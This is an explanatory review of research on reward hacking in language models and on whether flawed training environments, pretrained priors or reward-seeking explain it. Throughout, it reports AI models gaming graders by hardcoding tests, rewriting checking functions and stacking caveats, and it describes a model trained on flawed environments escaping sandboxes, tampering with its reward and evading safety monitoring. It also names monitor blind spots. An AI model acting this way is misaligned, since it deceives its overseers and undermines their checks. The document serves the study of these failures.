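# Do flawed training environments cause reward hacking in language models?

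## How flawed training environments come to reward cheating

Reward hacking occurs when a model in training earns reward in a way its designers did not intend, without doing the task. For example, a language model that should write a working program may write one that only recognises the test cases, and the automatic check counts it as a success. "Cheating" here means the same thing and implies nothing about motive. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) similarly judges cheating in evaluations by whether a solution violates the evaluator's intent, regardless of what the model understood about the rules.

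The problem is older than language models. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained to score points in a boat-racing game. The agent circled a lagoon, repeatedly hitting the same three targets, and never finished the race. Its average score was about 20 per cent higher than human players'.

### Pretraining and the training loop

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing and code. The resulting model gives a probability to every possible continuation of a text. When asked for a program, it sometimes produces a good one, often a broken one, and occasionally something odd. Many developers then finetune the model on worked examples. The probabilities, knowledge and dispositions it has when reinforcement learning begins are its pretrained prior. This prior matters because reinforcement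 learning works on what the model already produces at least occasionally.

In reinforcement learning, a model works inside an environment, which consists of a task and the tools, files and grader that go with it. The grader assigns the reward and can be a test suite, a script, a rubric or another model. For each task, the model samples several attempts and the grader scores each one. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights so that attempts like the high-scoring ones become more probable and attempts like the low-scoring ones become less probable. Ray (2026) points out in *Before the Model Learns the Bug* that the model can learn from repeated scores without seeing the grader's code.

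*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is the best-known open description of the loop. DeepSeek took a pretrained base model, gave it 32 questions at each training step and sampled 16 answers to each question. It graded the answers with fixed rules, comparing mathematical answers with known ones and running programs against predefined test cases. Over 10,400 steps, this produced more than five million graded attempts, too many for anyone to read. Training raised the model's accuracy on a mathematics competition from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. DeepSeek preferred fixed rules to a learned reward model partly because it had found learned reward models susceptible to reward hacking.

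To turn scores into updates, DeepSeek's method compares each attempt with the others in its group:

advantage = (reward of the attempt − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes an attempt more probable if it scores above its group's average (a positive advantage) and less probable if it scores below (a negative advantage). A cap limits how much a single update can change the model, and a small penalty discourages the model from drifting far from a reference copy. If every attempt in a group earns the same score, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that task.

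This formula's only input is the score, so it accounts for correctness only as far as the score reflects it. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, Rogero (2026) calls passing tests a proxy for working code. Gupta and Joshi (2026) conclude in *Checking the Checkers*, a synthesis of 58 studies on faulty graders, that the method amplifies whatever the grader accepts, including mistakes.

### A lookup table that passes three tests

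In a small coding task, a model must write a function that returns the sum of the digits of any positive whole number. The grader runs three cases, which the model can read: 12 should give 3, 305 should give 8, and 99 should give 18. The reward is 1 if all three pass and 0 otherwise. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a similarly simple grader as a teaching skeleton, which runs the model's program against a test file with a three-second limit and also returns 1 or 0.

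Suppose the model samples eight attempts. Two add up the digits correctly, and five contain bugs and fail. The last one looks up the input in a table that pairs 12 with 3, 305 with 8 and 99 with 18, instead of adding the digits. It has no answer for 4021, but the grader never tests that input, so the program gets a 1, just like the two correct ones.

The mean reward is now 3/8, or 0.375, and the standard deviation is about 0.48. Each passing attempt therefore has an advantage of (1 − 0.375) ÷ 0.48, or roughly +1.29, and each failing attempt has an advantage of about −0.77. The update reinforces the lookup program exactly as strongly as each honest program that passed.

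Small changes to the tests alter this a good deal. Here are the advantages for the same eight attempts under three versions of the grader:

| Attempts | Three cases | Three cases plus one the model cannot read | Three cases, one with a wrong expected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two honest, correct programs | +1.29 | +1.73 | −0.38 |
| One lookup program | +1.29 | −0.58 | +2.65 |
| Five buggy programs | −0.77 | −0.58 | −0.38 |

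In the middle version, the grader also checks that 4021 gives 7. The lookup program fails this test, so training now makes it less probable. (If the model could read this fourth case, it could add a fourth row to its lookup table.) In the last version, a test has a typo, so the grader requires 9 for the input 305. The honest programs return 8 and fail, while the lookup program returns the 9 it copied from the test. It is the only program in its group that passes, so it has the largest advantage in the table.

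The effect of many rounds of this depends on the mix of attempts. Suppose an idealised update multiplies each attempt's probability by a factor that depends only on its score. With the original three cases, the failures would gradually disappear, the honest programs would still outnumber the lookup two to one, and the lookup's share would rise from one attempt in eight to one in three. Its final share would be larger on a harder task, where honest successes are rarer. The result also depends on how likely the model is to sample a lookup program at all, since a program that is never sampled receives no reward.

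Some training environments check a program with only about three tests. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained models on MBPP, a standard set of short Python exercises with an average of 3.1 tests per task; an extended version has 105.4. Zhang also stresses that a weak test suite accepts the same wrong program every time. A model can therefore learn to write that program to get the reward. Random grading errors, by contrast, mostly slow learning, according to Gupta and Joshi's reading of the literature, because no way of writing the answer reliably gets a wrong one accepted.

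Lookup programs also appear in real training data. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) examined solutions that had passed their tests and were then used to train an open coding agent. One solution identified the random seeds that the tests used and returned answers from a built-in table. Another made an exception for the exact path that the test inspected. The developers used these solutions for finetuning, not reinforcement learning, but they chose solutions that passed the tests, so the tests functioned as a reward.

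The same trick works outside programming. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of eastbound and westbound trains and asked for the rule that separated the two groups, such as that a train is eastbound if it carries a red car. Some models, including GPT-5, sometimes listed the answers instead ("train0 is eastbound, train1 is eastbound," and so on). These lists passed because the checker tested only whether the output gave the right direction for the trains in the example.

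### Exploits, flaws and grading errors

An exploit is a particular way of earning reward without doing the task, such as the digit-sum table. An environment flaw is a defect that makes an exploit possible or leaves no honest way to earn reward. In coding environments, these flaws range from test suites that check too little to test files that the model can overwrite.

A grader can pass a wrong solution (false acceptance) or fail a correct one (false rejection). Much of the literature calls these errors false positives and false negatives. Ray defines the false acceptance rate as the share of wrong attempts that pass, and the false rejection rate as the share of correct attempts that fail. False rejection is a well-known problem in mathematics, where a checker that compares text may reject "0.5" when the answer key has "1/2". Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which four configurations of widely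 used mathematics graders accepted between 53.8 and 95.2 per cent of answers mathematically identical to the key.

At the extreme, a grader rejects every solution that follows the rules, which makes the task impossible. A task is hackable if someone has shown that its grader accepts at least one wrong solution. The digit sum task with the mistyped test is both impossible and hackable.

False acceptance and cheating overlap but are not the same. A program that adds up only the first three digits would also pass the digit-sum tests, but people would consider that just a bug. The wrong programs that earned reward in Zhang's training runs likewise read as honest attempts. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) also separates the two when it tests models on ordinary coding exercises. It uses a second language model to look for signs of cheating, such as values copied from the tests,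 and doesn't count every program that passes the visible tests and fails the hidden ones as a cheat. The number of hackable tasks therefore measures flaws in the graders, and it is not enough on its own to estimate how often a model cheats.

### Hacking rates in training and afterwards

The hacking rate is the share of attempts that use an exploit. Researchers measure it both during training and in later tests, and the two rates are easy to confuse. During training, they count exploits while the model is still being updated, in environments where the exploit may be earning reward. In a later test, the weights are fixed, the model receives no reward, and the tasks may be unlike anything in training. A high rate during training shows that training is reinforcing an exploit, while a high rate in a later test shows that the model uses exploits outside training, though the test alone cannot show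 where it learned to do so.

Khalifa and colleagues report both kinds of figure for a single model. In their environment, an arithmetic puzzle, the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. It can write to both the solution file and the test file, so it can either solve the puzzle or rewrite the test. The researchers first finetuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on example solutions, about 1.2 per cent of which cheated, and then applied reinforcement learning.

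The hacking rate peaked between 80 and 90 per cent during training. In a test afterwards on the same kind of puzzle, it was 96.3 per cent when the model always gave its most probable output and 85.0 per cent when it sampled more freely. On HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming exercises, the rate was 38 per cent, up from 3 per cent before any of this training. The 38 per cent also has a different base, since it counts cheats only among solutions that passed the visible tests. A single cheating rate for this model therefore means little without the task, the sampling method and the base.

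### The question and three answers

Adding a fourth test case to the digit-sum task made the lookup program's advantage negative. Changing an environment or grader so that a known exploit no longer earns reward is called hardening. It suggests a way to test where cheating comes from. If flaws in the environments set the hacking rate, repairing those flaws should end the cheating.

Researchers have given three main explanations for how often a model cheats. The first is flaws in the training environments. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) leans toward this view, calling environments that are vulnerable to cheating, or impossible to solve without it, "disproportionately large contributors to misaligned behavior". The second is the model's pretrained prior. On this view, the same flaw can produce heavy cheating in one model and almost none in another. The third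 is that training against graders teaches a model reward-seeking, the habit of choosing actions by what it believes its grader rewards, and that this habit can persist after any particular flaw is fixed.

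## The case that flaws in environments set the rate of cheating

People who blame the environments argue that training reinforces whatever the grader accepts, so a model's rate of cheating should rise with the number of flawed tasks it trains on. This view has practical appeal because it makes cheating a quality-control problem.

Hardly anyone disputes that flawed environments can teach models to cheat. The essay *Simulated Users & Sad AIs* calls this the baseline hypothesis "that everyone shares", and adds that even a careful builder can easily make a task that only a cheat can pass. Its example is FrontierMath, a set of difficult math problems from the research group Epoch AI. Expert mathematicians review each problem for correctness and ambiguity, which may take hours. FrontierMath is meant for testing, not training, but a developer could train on something like it. Any problem with a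 wrong official answer would then reward a model only for reaching that answer by some route other than correct mathematics.

The dispute is over how much of the cheating this mechanism accounts for. Anthropic's claim that flawed environments are "disproportionately large contributors" is true only if they teach models to cheat in training and that cheating carries over into worse conduct elsewhere. Evidence from Anthropic's production history mostly concerns the first condition, and its experiment with 80 flawed environments mostly concerns the second.

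### Anthropic's production record

Anthropic published its account on 31 August 2026, a month after disclosing that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. It hypothesises that these incidents were at least partly related to flaws it had failed to remove from training.

Claude Sonnet 3.7, a model from early 2025, tended to reward hack, and Anthropic did not detect this until late in training. The company then began building tools to watch for bad habits that models pick up during reinforcement learning. These grew from a handful of classifiers into an automated review of every environment before and during a training run.

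In February 2026 the monitoring led Anthropic to throw away three days of training on a new model, Claude Mythos Preview. The model had started writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies, even on tasks where nobody had mentioned a reviewer. Anthropic traces this habit to environments whose prompts did include one. The model also kept piling on disclaimers and caveats to game a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic went back to weights saved before the model learned these habits, changed the environments, and resumed training.

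This is the most persuasive episode in the record because we know when the habits appeared and, in one case, which environments they started in. The saved copy lacked them, and the model had them three days later. The disclaimers are a clear example of a model gaming a grader, since caveats earned the honesty reward and the model produced more of them. The notes to the reviewer are harder to classify. They started in particular environments but spread to tasks that lacked the feature that had prompted them. Someone who thinks models learn to seek reward could cite the same episode, because they would also expect this spread if the model was learning to address whoever gives the reward.

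The rollback was also nearly a clean test, because Anthropic restarted from the same weights with altered environments. If the habits did not return, that would be good evidence that the environments had caused them. Anthropic says it made the changes to stop the model learning the habits again, but it does not report whether they worked. It comes closest to answering this in its *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026), where it judges that it had "mitigated but not eliminated" the direct effects of reward hacking in Mythos Preview.

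By spring, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could vet them. A person had to rule on each one that the monitors flagged, and exploits and misconfigurations were arriving faster than staff could filter or fix them. The company had also discovered an unrelated fault. According to the April update, the code that computed the reward had access to the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts, in about 8 per cent of training episodes. Developers try to avoid this because it might teach a model to hide its reasoning.

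In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production environments for about a month. It rebuilt the underlying software and made rewards and environments conform to a common specification. The people responsible for each environment tested and repaired it, and every repaired environment had to pass a new review before it could be used in another training run. During the freeze, Anthropic flagged over 10 per cent of the environments in its production mix and reinstated them only after they were fixed.

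The 10 per cent probably includes environments that never rewarded an exploit, because the flagged problems ranged from reward hacking to broken tasks and misconfiguration. Auriel W, who has worked on reinforcement learning for Google's Gemini models, describes a simulated sales system that, under heavy load, returns customer records several minutes out of date. The model acts sensibly on the old records, loses reward for it, and learns to avoid the correct procedure, all without cheating. The figure also counts environments rather than attempts, so it does not show how much of the training took place in the flagged ones.

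The monitors missed some flawed environments. They flagged others, but human reviewers dismissed the flags as false alarms, which left those environments in training longer than they should have been. Anthropic has since been tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

According to the April update, Anthropic tested a key component of its training monitor on a set of realistic exploits. The component caught about 90 per cent of them often enough to rate them a severe issue. It was unreliable on exploits in which a model did only the part of the task that the grader would check, and on one in which the model stated a wrong answer so confidently that a grader model accepted it. These look more like ordinary work than a rewritten test file does. If the environment reviews also miss flaws that allow this kind of exploit, the remaining flaws will tend to teach models the subtler kinds of cheating.

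Anthropic also paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks in the summer, after the cybersecurity incidents. The news site Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* reports that the company said this pause was meant to give it time to deploy real-time monitoring and harden its sandboxes, the sealed-off computers in which models work. Those measures are mainly containment, so the evidence about repairing tasks and graders comes from the April freeze.

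### Eighty flawed environments

To see what a model trained without these protections would do, Anthropic trained an Opus-class model (Opus is its line of large models) on 80 real training environments with known flaws. In some, monitoring had identified cheating during at least one actual training run. In the others, quality reviewers had found that a model could cheat.

The resulting model strongly pursued high scores and would do potentially harmful things to succeed at a task. In simulated cybersecurity scenarios, some modelled on the summer's incidents at Anthropic and OpenAI, it tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. It would also tamper with its own reward function and give advice on making bioweapons when that would satisfy a grader, and it repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring to cheat. A second language model made up the result of every action, so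 no real system was in danger. Anthropic ran the same cybersecurity simulations on the version of the model from before this training and on several of its public models, and none misbehaved as much.

The design has two strengths. The environments came from Anthropic's own production work, so they are not toy examples. The comparison with an earlier version of the model, which shares its pretraining, also shows that something in the added training produced the change.

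It is less clear that the flaws themselves caused the effect. The August post compares the trained model with an earlier version of itself and with public models, but not with a copy given the same amount of training on repaired versions of the same 80 environments. Some of the effect could therefore come from heavy training on tasks of this type, whether or not the graders were sound. Comparisons that hold the rest of training fixed are better evidence.

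Some of the 80 environments qualified because a model had already cheated in them, so the sample favors flaws that models find and use over flaws they never discover. The experiment therefore shows what exploited flaws can do, but it is weak evidence about the average flaw in a production mix.

All 80 environments were flawed, whereas Anthropic flagged a little over a tenth of its production mix. The August account doesn't show how misbehaviour changes as the flawed share rises from a few per cent to 100 per cent. It might grow in proportion, or it might stay low until cheating is rewarded often enough for the model to try it everywhere. The claim that flaws set the *rate* of cheating depends mostly on which of these patterns holds. There is good evidence for Anthropic's more modest conclusion that substantial reward hacking in training *can* make a model willing to take long sequences of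 potentially harmful actions.

### Outsourced tasks and compounding flaws

Developers keep training on flawed environments despite the damage the flaws may do, largely because they need so many environments. Barber and Denain, writing for Epoch AI, cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. Much of the work of building them is dull. The industry newsletter SemiAnalysis explained in January 2026 that an environment for teaching a model to use a computer may require engineers to replicate an existing website. This work is slow, so AI labs have outsourced a lot of it.

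Training environments often arrive broken, according to Auriel W, who has spent years reading training transcripts. One example is a simulated customer-support desk that gives reward whenever a ticket changes from "open" to "resolved". The fastest way to earn reward is to click "resolve", whether or not the customer still has the problem, so a model trained there learns to close tickets. The designers measured the wrong thing, and a reviewer looking for bugs in the code might find none.

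CMLKevin and Sun (2026), in *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety*, make the same complaint about the vendors that supply Chinese labs. They report that two thirds of the environments Xiaomi released for its MiMo v2.6 model had leaks in their Git logs, the record of past changes to a code project. They say the problem is neglected because project leads want their senior researchers working on capabilities and few companies want to slow down. They are planning their own auditing programme, so they have an interest in the problem being large, and they do not explain how they counted the leaks.

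Will Brown, who leads applied research at Prime Intellect, which makes tools for building environments, extended the argument in September 2026. Brown argued that hastily outsourced, buggy tasks teach models low-grade hacking, and that those models then help build and check the next tasks. Flaws in one generation of environments would then produce more flaws in the next.

Models already do much of this work. In a talk to engineers, *Reinforcement Learning without Verifiable Rewards*, Brown (2026) describes how builders can make tasks from documents. One model writes a question and answer from a document, and other models check that the question can be answered using the document. The builders then withhold the document from the model in training, so that it has to find the evidence itself. Models can also judge finished attempts and draft the rubrics for judging later ones. A model with lax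 standards could let a bad task through at any of these steps.

Filtering tasks by pass rate can also favor flawed ones. Builders like to keep tasks that some attempts pass and others fail, because, as DeepSeek's formula showed, a model learns nothing from a group of identical scores. No honest program can pass the digit-sum task with the mistyped test, so if all eight attempts are honest, all eight fail and the filter drops the task. If one attempt copies the wrong value out of the test, the pass rate is one in eight, as it might be for a hard but solvable problem, and the task stays in. A filter meant to remove impossible tasks would thus keep the ones that reward cheating, and it would keep more of them as the model making the attempts became more inclined to cheat.

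The strength of this loop depends on how well environments are checked. Brown says in the talk that models acting as judges can often recognise hacks that a person would find obvious in hindsight. A model that cheats when solving tasks may therefore still catch cheating when grading them. Brown also recommends searching the graders for backdoors and testing each environment with a short training run, since some weaknesses appear only once a model is being trained to score well. The loop compounds only if bad tasks are added faster than these checks remove them. Anthropic reports that problems outpaced its reviewers in spring 2026, so this can happen even at a company that is trying to prevent it.

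Brown's argument also complicates the view that flaws in current environments set the rate of hacking. If a model carries habits from old environments into new ones, the rate depends on past flaws as well as present ones. A developer could fix every environment it owns and still start the next run with a model that had already learned to hack, or with training data written by such a model.

### Weak points in the evidence

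The most detailed evidence for this view comes from Anthropic's description of its own training. Anthropic has admitted to some embarrassing failures, which makes its account more credible, but flawed environments are also a fairly comfortable explanation for a developer because engineers can fix them. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI have pointed to their reinforcement learning environments as a source of the problem. Agreement from a rival partly corroborates Anthropic's account, though both companies have the same reason to prefer a fixable cause.

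The more serious gap is that Anthropic gives no hacking rates from before and after the April freeze. Without them, nobody outside the company can judge its claim that the flaws made a "disproportionately large" contribution. Anthropic could have tested a model trained before the repairs and one trained after them on the same fresh tasks. If fixing about a tenth of the environments had cut cheating by nine tenths, the result would more than support the claim, whereas a cut of one tenth would suggest that the flawed environments contributed roughly in proportion to their number. The published record of the freeze is compatible with either result. In the April update, Anthropic also acknowledges that it had not quantified how well its environment checks worked.

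Even a large fall in the rate of misbehaviour would be hard to attribute to repaired graders, because several other changes made at about the same time could each have lowered it. The freeze combined repaired tasks with a new specification, new review procedures and safeguards against accidental training on the chain of thought. Shortly before it, Anthropic had added environments to Mythos Preview's training that penalise the model for gaining access it should not have, for destructive workarounds and for going beyond the scope of a task. It was also using inoculation prompting, in which the training instructions describe an exploit as allowed, so that a model that uses it is less likely to become badly behaved in general.

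One of Anthropic's August findings counts against the strongest form of this view, that flaws alone set the rate of cheating. The company reports evidence that alignment training environments, which train for good conduct, can substantially reduce reward hacking and reward-seeking.

Anthropic had also given the environments a smaller role a few months earlier. The April update does include the direct route, in which a model learns to hardcode tests during training and then hardcodes them for users. But in that update Anthropic attributes blackmail by Claude models to pretraining that later training had not sufficiently suppressed. Anthropic attributed the reckless workarounds that Mythos Preview sometimes used inside the company mainly to accidental misgeneralisation. It named gaps in what training covered as an important root cause, and said that errors in environment construction "may also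 have contributed". The April and August statements concern partly different behaviour, so they don't flatly contradict each other, but together they suggest that the company had no settled account of where its models' misconduct came from.

In its August post, Anthropic does not claim that cheating in training is the only cause of alignment problems, or even of the incidents that prompted the post. In a follow-up assessment in September, Anthropic looked for the origin of the biased reasoning in the most worrying incident and found no single root cause.

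In at least one case, researchers also supplied a flaw and saw little cheating. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes training runs in which coding models worked against a checker with a built-in weakness. The models learned to exploit it very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt explicitly told them to look for exploits.

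## The case that what the model learned before reinforcement learning decides

EleutherAI's models learned to exploit a weak checker very slowly, if at all. People who explain cheating by the pretrained prior would expect this, since a model gets no reward for an exploit it never tries. On this view, a flaw makes cheating possible, but whether the model cheats depends on what it already knows and is inclined to do.

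A training run gives a model many chances to stumble on an exploit, but the number is limited. In Countdown-Code, the arithmetic puzzle in which a model can either solve the problem or tamper with the test, Khalifa and colleagues went through about 4,000 puzzles five times and sampled eight attempts at each puzzle every time, for a total of roughly 160,000 attempts. With the same flaw in the environment, a model that tampers once in a hundred attempts would be rewarded for it about 1,600 times, even if training never made tampering more frequent, while one that tampers once in a million attempts would have about an 85 per cent chance of never tampering during the run.

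The best evidence for this view comes from the worked examples that developers use for finetuning, which shape the prior along with pretraining itself.

### A few cheats among the worked examples

In Countdown-Code, the solution file holds the numbers, the target and a blank for the answer, and the model earns reward if a checking function in the test file returns "True". The researchers also check each answer against the original numbers and target, so they know when the model cheated to earn the reward. They don't use this second check in training.

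To make worked examples, the researchers asked OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini for about 16,000 solutions. Nobody told o4-mini to cheat, but it sometimes did when it could not find an answer, for example by rewriting the checking function so that it always returned "True". The researchers then followed a common practice and kept every solution that passed the test. This left 15,599 examples, of which about 1.2 per cent (fewer than 200) were cheats.

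Eight small open models first went straight into reinforcement learning, without these examples. All eight could edit both files, but only two, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to cheat. The other six got better at the puzzle. So a flaw they could exploit and a reward for exploiting it were not enough to make most of these models cheat.

Khalifa and colleagues then finetuned the six honest models on the worked examples and repeated the reinforcement learning. The models still almost never cheated at the start of this training, but within about 100 steps cheating rose sharply in several. It peaked between 80 and 90 per cent in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B stayed below 20 per cent, and Llama-3.1-8B hardly cheated.

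In the most telling comparison, the researchers removed the cheats from the worked examples, finetuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the rest, and ran the same reinforcement learning with the same flaw. Cheating stayed near zero throughout, and the model ended up solving about 78 per cent of the puzzles honestly, more than in any other version of the experiment. With the cheats left in, a difference of fewer than 200 examples, the model had nearly always cheated.

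People who blame the environments can draw on the same experiment, though. In another version, the researchers left the cheats in the worked examples and changed the reward, so that an attempt that tampered with a file lost a quarter, a half or three quarters of its reward. That also brought cheating below 20 per cent. Here are the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct side by side:

| Worked examples | Tampering earns full reward | Tampering earns reduced reward |
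|---|---|---|
| About 1.2 per cent cheats | Peak of 80 to 90 per cent cheating | Below 20 per cent |
| Cheats removed | Near zero | Not tested |

Heavy cheating appeared only when the model had both seen a few cheats and could earn full reward for cheating. Changing either condition prevented most of it, so it makes little sense to call one of them the real cause in this model. Larger penalties for cheating during training also reduced it on ordinary programming exercises, from 38 per cent to as low as 15 per cent on HumanEval.

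The proportion of cheats in the examples matters too. Khalifa and colleagues finetuned three of the smaller models on sets of 2,000 examples, of which 5, 10 or 20 per cent were cheats. Llama-3.2-3B had looked fairly resistant to cheating after finetuning on the original examples, but it reached a cheating rate of about 80 per cent with each of the three sets. The 5 per cent set contained only 100 cheats, fewer than the original examples did, so the proportion seems to matter more than the number.

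Qwen2.5-3B's cheating levelled off at about 19 per cent after the set of worked examples with the fewest cheats, but reached about 60 per cent with no worked examples. That set was 95 per cent honest, so it may have reduced cheating by making honest solutions more likely. The comparison is rough, because the 60 per cent comes from a test after training and the 19 per cent from the training run itself.

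The examples may also influence which exploit a model uses. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had seen o4-mini's cheats, almost always rewrote the checking function, as o4-mini had done. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone, changed the problem instead. In one puzzle, where it had to make 57 from 6, 83, 96 and 10, it reached 96 + 83 + 6 − 10 = 175 and then changed the target to 175. The examples may not explain all of the difference, because the models are different too, but one would expect this pattern if reinforcement learning amplifies whatever form of cheating the model already produces.

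This evidence supports an effect of worked examples more strongly than an effect of pretraining. It also doesn't show where the cheats came from, since o4-mini may have learned to cheat in flawed environments when OpenAI trained it with reinforcement learning. The cheats then got into the worked examples because the researchers' filter kept anything that passed a test the model could rewrite. That filter was a grader with a high false acceptance rate, used one stage before reinforcement learning. The experiment gives developers reason to check their finetuning data as carefully as their environments, a conclusion both camps could accept.

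### Cheating that no grader rewarded

Two experiments from 2025 suggest that a model can learn to cheat from training that never rewards cheating, which would mean that flawed graders are not the only source of cheating.

Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, gave a model coding problems that included an incorrect test, along with an instruction that encouraged it to cheat. They discarded every answer in which it cheated, then trained the model on the honest answers with the instruction removed. The model still became more likely to cheat, and this can happen even when the evaluation problems come from the same distribution as the training problems.

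A few cheats may have remained in the training data, but they would be a very small part of it. The set had only 146 examples, so Azarbal could read many of them by hand, and removed two or three cheats that an automated judge had missed.

The researchers think the model learned from the reasoning that came before the honest answers. Half of the reasoning traces mention a test case, 32 per cent contain a stated intention to pass the tests, and 20 per cent include a remark that one of the tests is wrong. A model that learns to reason about tests in this way might cheat later, even though the answers it was trained on were honest. But when one of the researchers read ten of the traces, seven looked innocent. Either a minority of suspicious traces had a large effect, or the innocent-looking ones also influenced the model in a way that is hard to detect by reading them.

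This result undermines the common inference that if a model cheats in use, some grader must have rewarded similar cheats in training. Even a perfect grader checks only the answer, so it would reward an honest solution that the model reached by thinking mainly about how to pass the tests. But the result does not show that pretraining determines how much a model cheats, because further training changed the model. The method was also unusual, since the honest answers came from a model that had just been encouraged to cheat.

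In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues tested something closer to pretraining. The experiment dates from January 2025, so the models are several generations old. They used synthetic document finetuning, in which researchers train a model on invented articles and papers so that it comes to know or believe their contents. One set of documents described Claude as often reward hacking, and the other described it as never doing so. The documents discussed cheating but contained no examples of it to copy.

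Training on these documents could raise or lower the model's rate of reward hacking, depending on the set. Ordinary pretraining data also contains a lot of writing about AI systems that cheat, including research on reward hacking. If a model treats such writing as information about how systems like itself behave, two developers with different pretraining data could use the same flawed environment and get different amounts of cheating.

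The effect was much weaker after the kind of further training developers use to turn a pretrained model into an assistant. The most severe behaviour, such as overwriting test functions, disappeared, though slightly higher rates of milder reward hacking persisted. Hu and colleagues also ask readers to treat the work as preliminary. They show that training on text about cheating can influence a model's behaviour, but results from a concentrated set of invented documents are weak evidence of how strongly the scattered discussion in real pretraining data does so. Researchers at Anthropic later used the same technique to teach a model about particular exploits before training it in production environments, where it did learn to cheat.

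Exposure to cheating can also make models cheat without any training. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. The agents worked in teams and could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions. Agents that rarely cheated alone cheated 94 per cent of the time after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat. When they moved to a new problem with an empty record, 70 per cent cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of agents that had previously seen only an empty record.

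The experiments never changed the agents' weights, so they did not teach the agents anything the way reinforcement learning would. The models could already cheat, and seeing an example made them much more likely to do it. Even a failed example had some effect, since 34 per cent of agents cheated after seeing a cheat that an AI reviewer had rejected.

However, nearly every agent copied a cheat when Vaid labelled it as accepted, so the agents were also responding to what seemed to earn approval. A third of the agents cheated without an example to follow, after learning that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Both results are what we would expect if models learn to seek reward. The models had also already been through their developers' reinforcement learning, so we cannot tell from these experiments whether their readiness to copy a cheat came from that training or from an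 earlier stage.

### The same tests, different models

Another argument for the prior is that models behave very differently when they have the same opportunity to cheat. In December 2026, Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for safety, launched the public *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of reward hacking. The test measures the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1 per cent.

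At the other end, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8 per cent and xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9 per cent, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). The scenarios come from 11 environments, and Gray Swan ran each variant five times, so the scores for individual models are quite uncertain. Claude Opus 5.5's score of 4.1 per cent, for example, has a confidence interval from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent. The order of the best few models therefore means little, but chance could not plausibly explain a gap as large as the one between GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

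Gray Swan defines cheating broadly, to include tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software builds. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. That is bad conduct, but it is less obviously an attempt to fool a grader than rewriting a test file. Some of the difference between models may therefore reflect how careful they are with other people's property.

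Models from the same developer also vary widely. Gray Swan gives 8.0 per cent for Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6 per cent for Gemini 4 Hydrogen, both far below Gemini 3.8 Flash. So the differences are not due to something that all of one company's models share.

An earlier comparison found a similar pattern with older models. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, published in May, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) tested models in eight settings, five of which involved no coding. In one, the model works in sales and can reach its quota only by logging an invalid sale. In another, it has to summarise several articles, one of which is missing, and it knows that the check covers only the format of the answer, so an invented summary would pass.

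Every frontier model tested exploited most of the settings at least some of the time. Grok 4 exploited them the most, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 the least. Sonnet 3.7's low score is surprising because Anthropic has traced that model's habit of writing special cases for tests at least partly to training that rewarded it. The low score fits the view that rewarded exploits do not determine how a model behaves elsewhere. But Sonnet 3.7's known habit concerned code, and most of these settings did not, so its training may have taught it a narrower form of cheating than the study measured.

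The models also responded differently to the same instructions. In the settings where no honest solution was possible, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues told the models that they could skip the task or stop. This greatly reduced exploits by OpenAI and xAI models, but had no effect on the others or slightly increased their exploits. Explicitly telling the models not to use the exploit lowered the rate for every model except Sonnet 3.7, whose rate was already low. It almost eliminated invalid sales but helped less with coding. Since the models could evidently follow the rule when given it, much of the difference between them in the sales setting seems to come from how they behave without it.

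These comparisons give every model the same test, but each developer uses its own pretraining data and reinforcement learning environments. Gemini 3.8 Flash may cheat more than GPT-6.2 Astra because its environments rewarded more cheating, because it was already more inclined to cheat before reinforcement learning, or because Google did less to train it not to cheat. Gray Swan's figures cannot separate these explanations. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) found a smaller spread, from 0 to 13.9 per cent across 13 models. It has the same problem, except that one pair of DeepSeek models allows a closer comparison.

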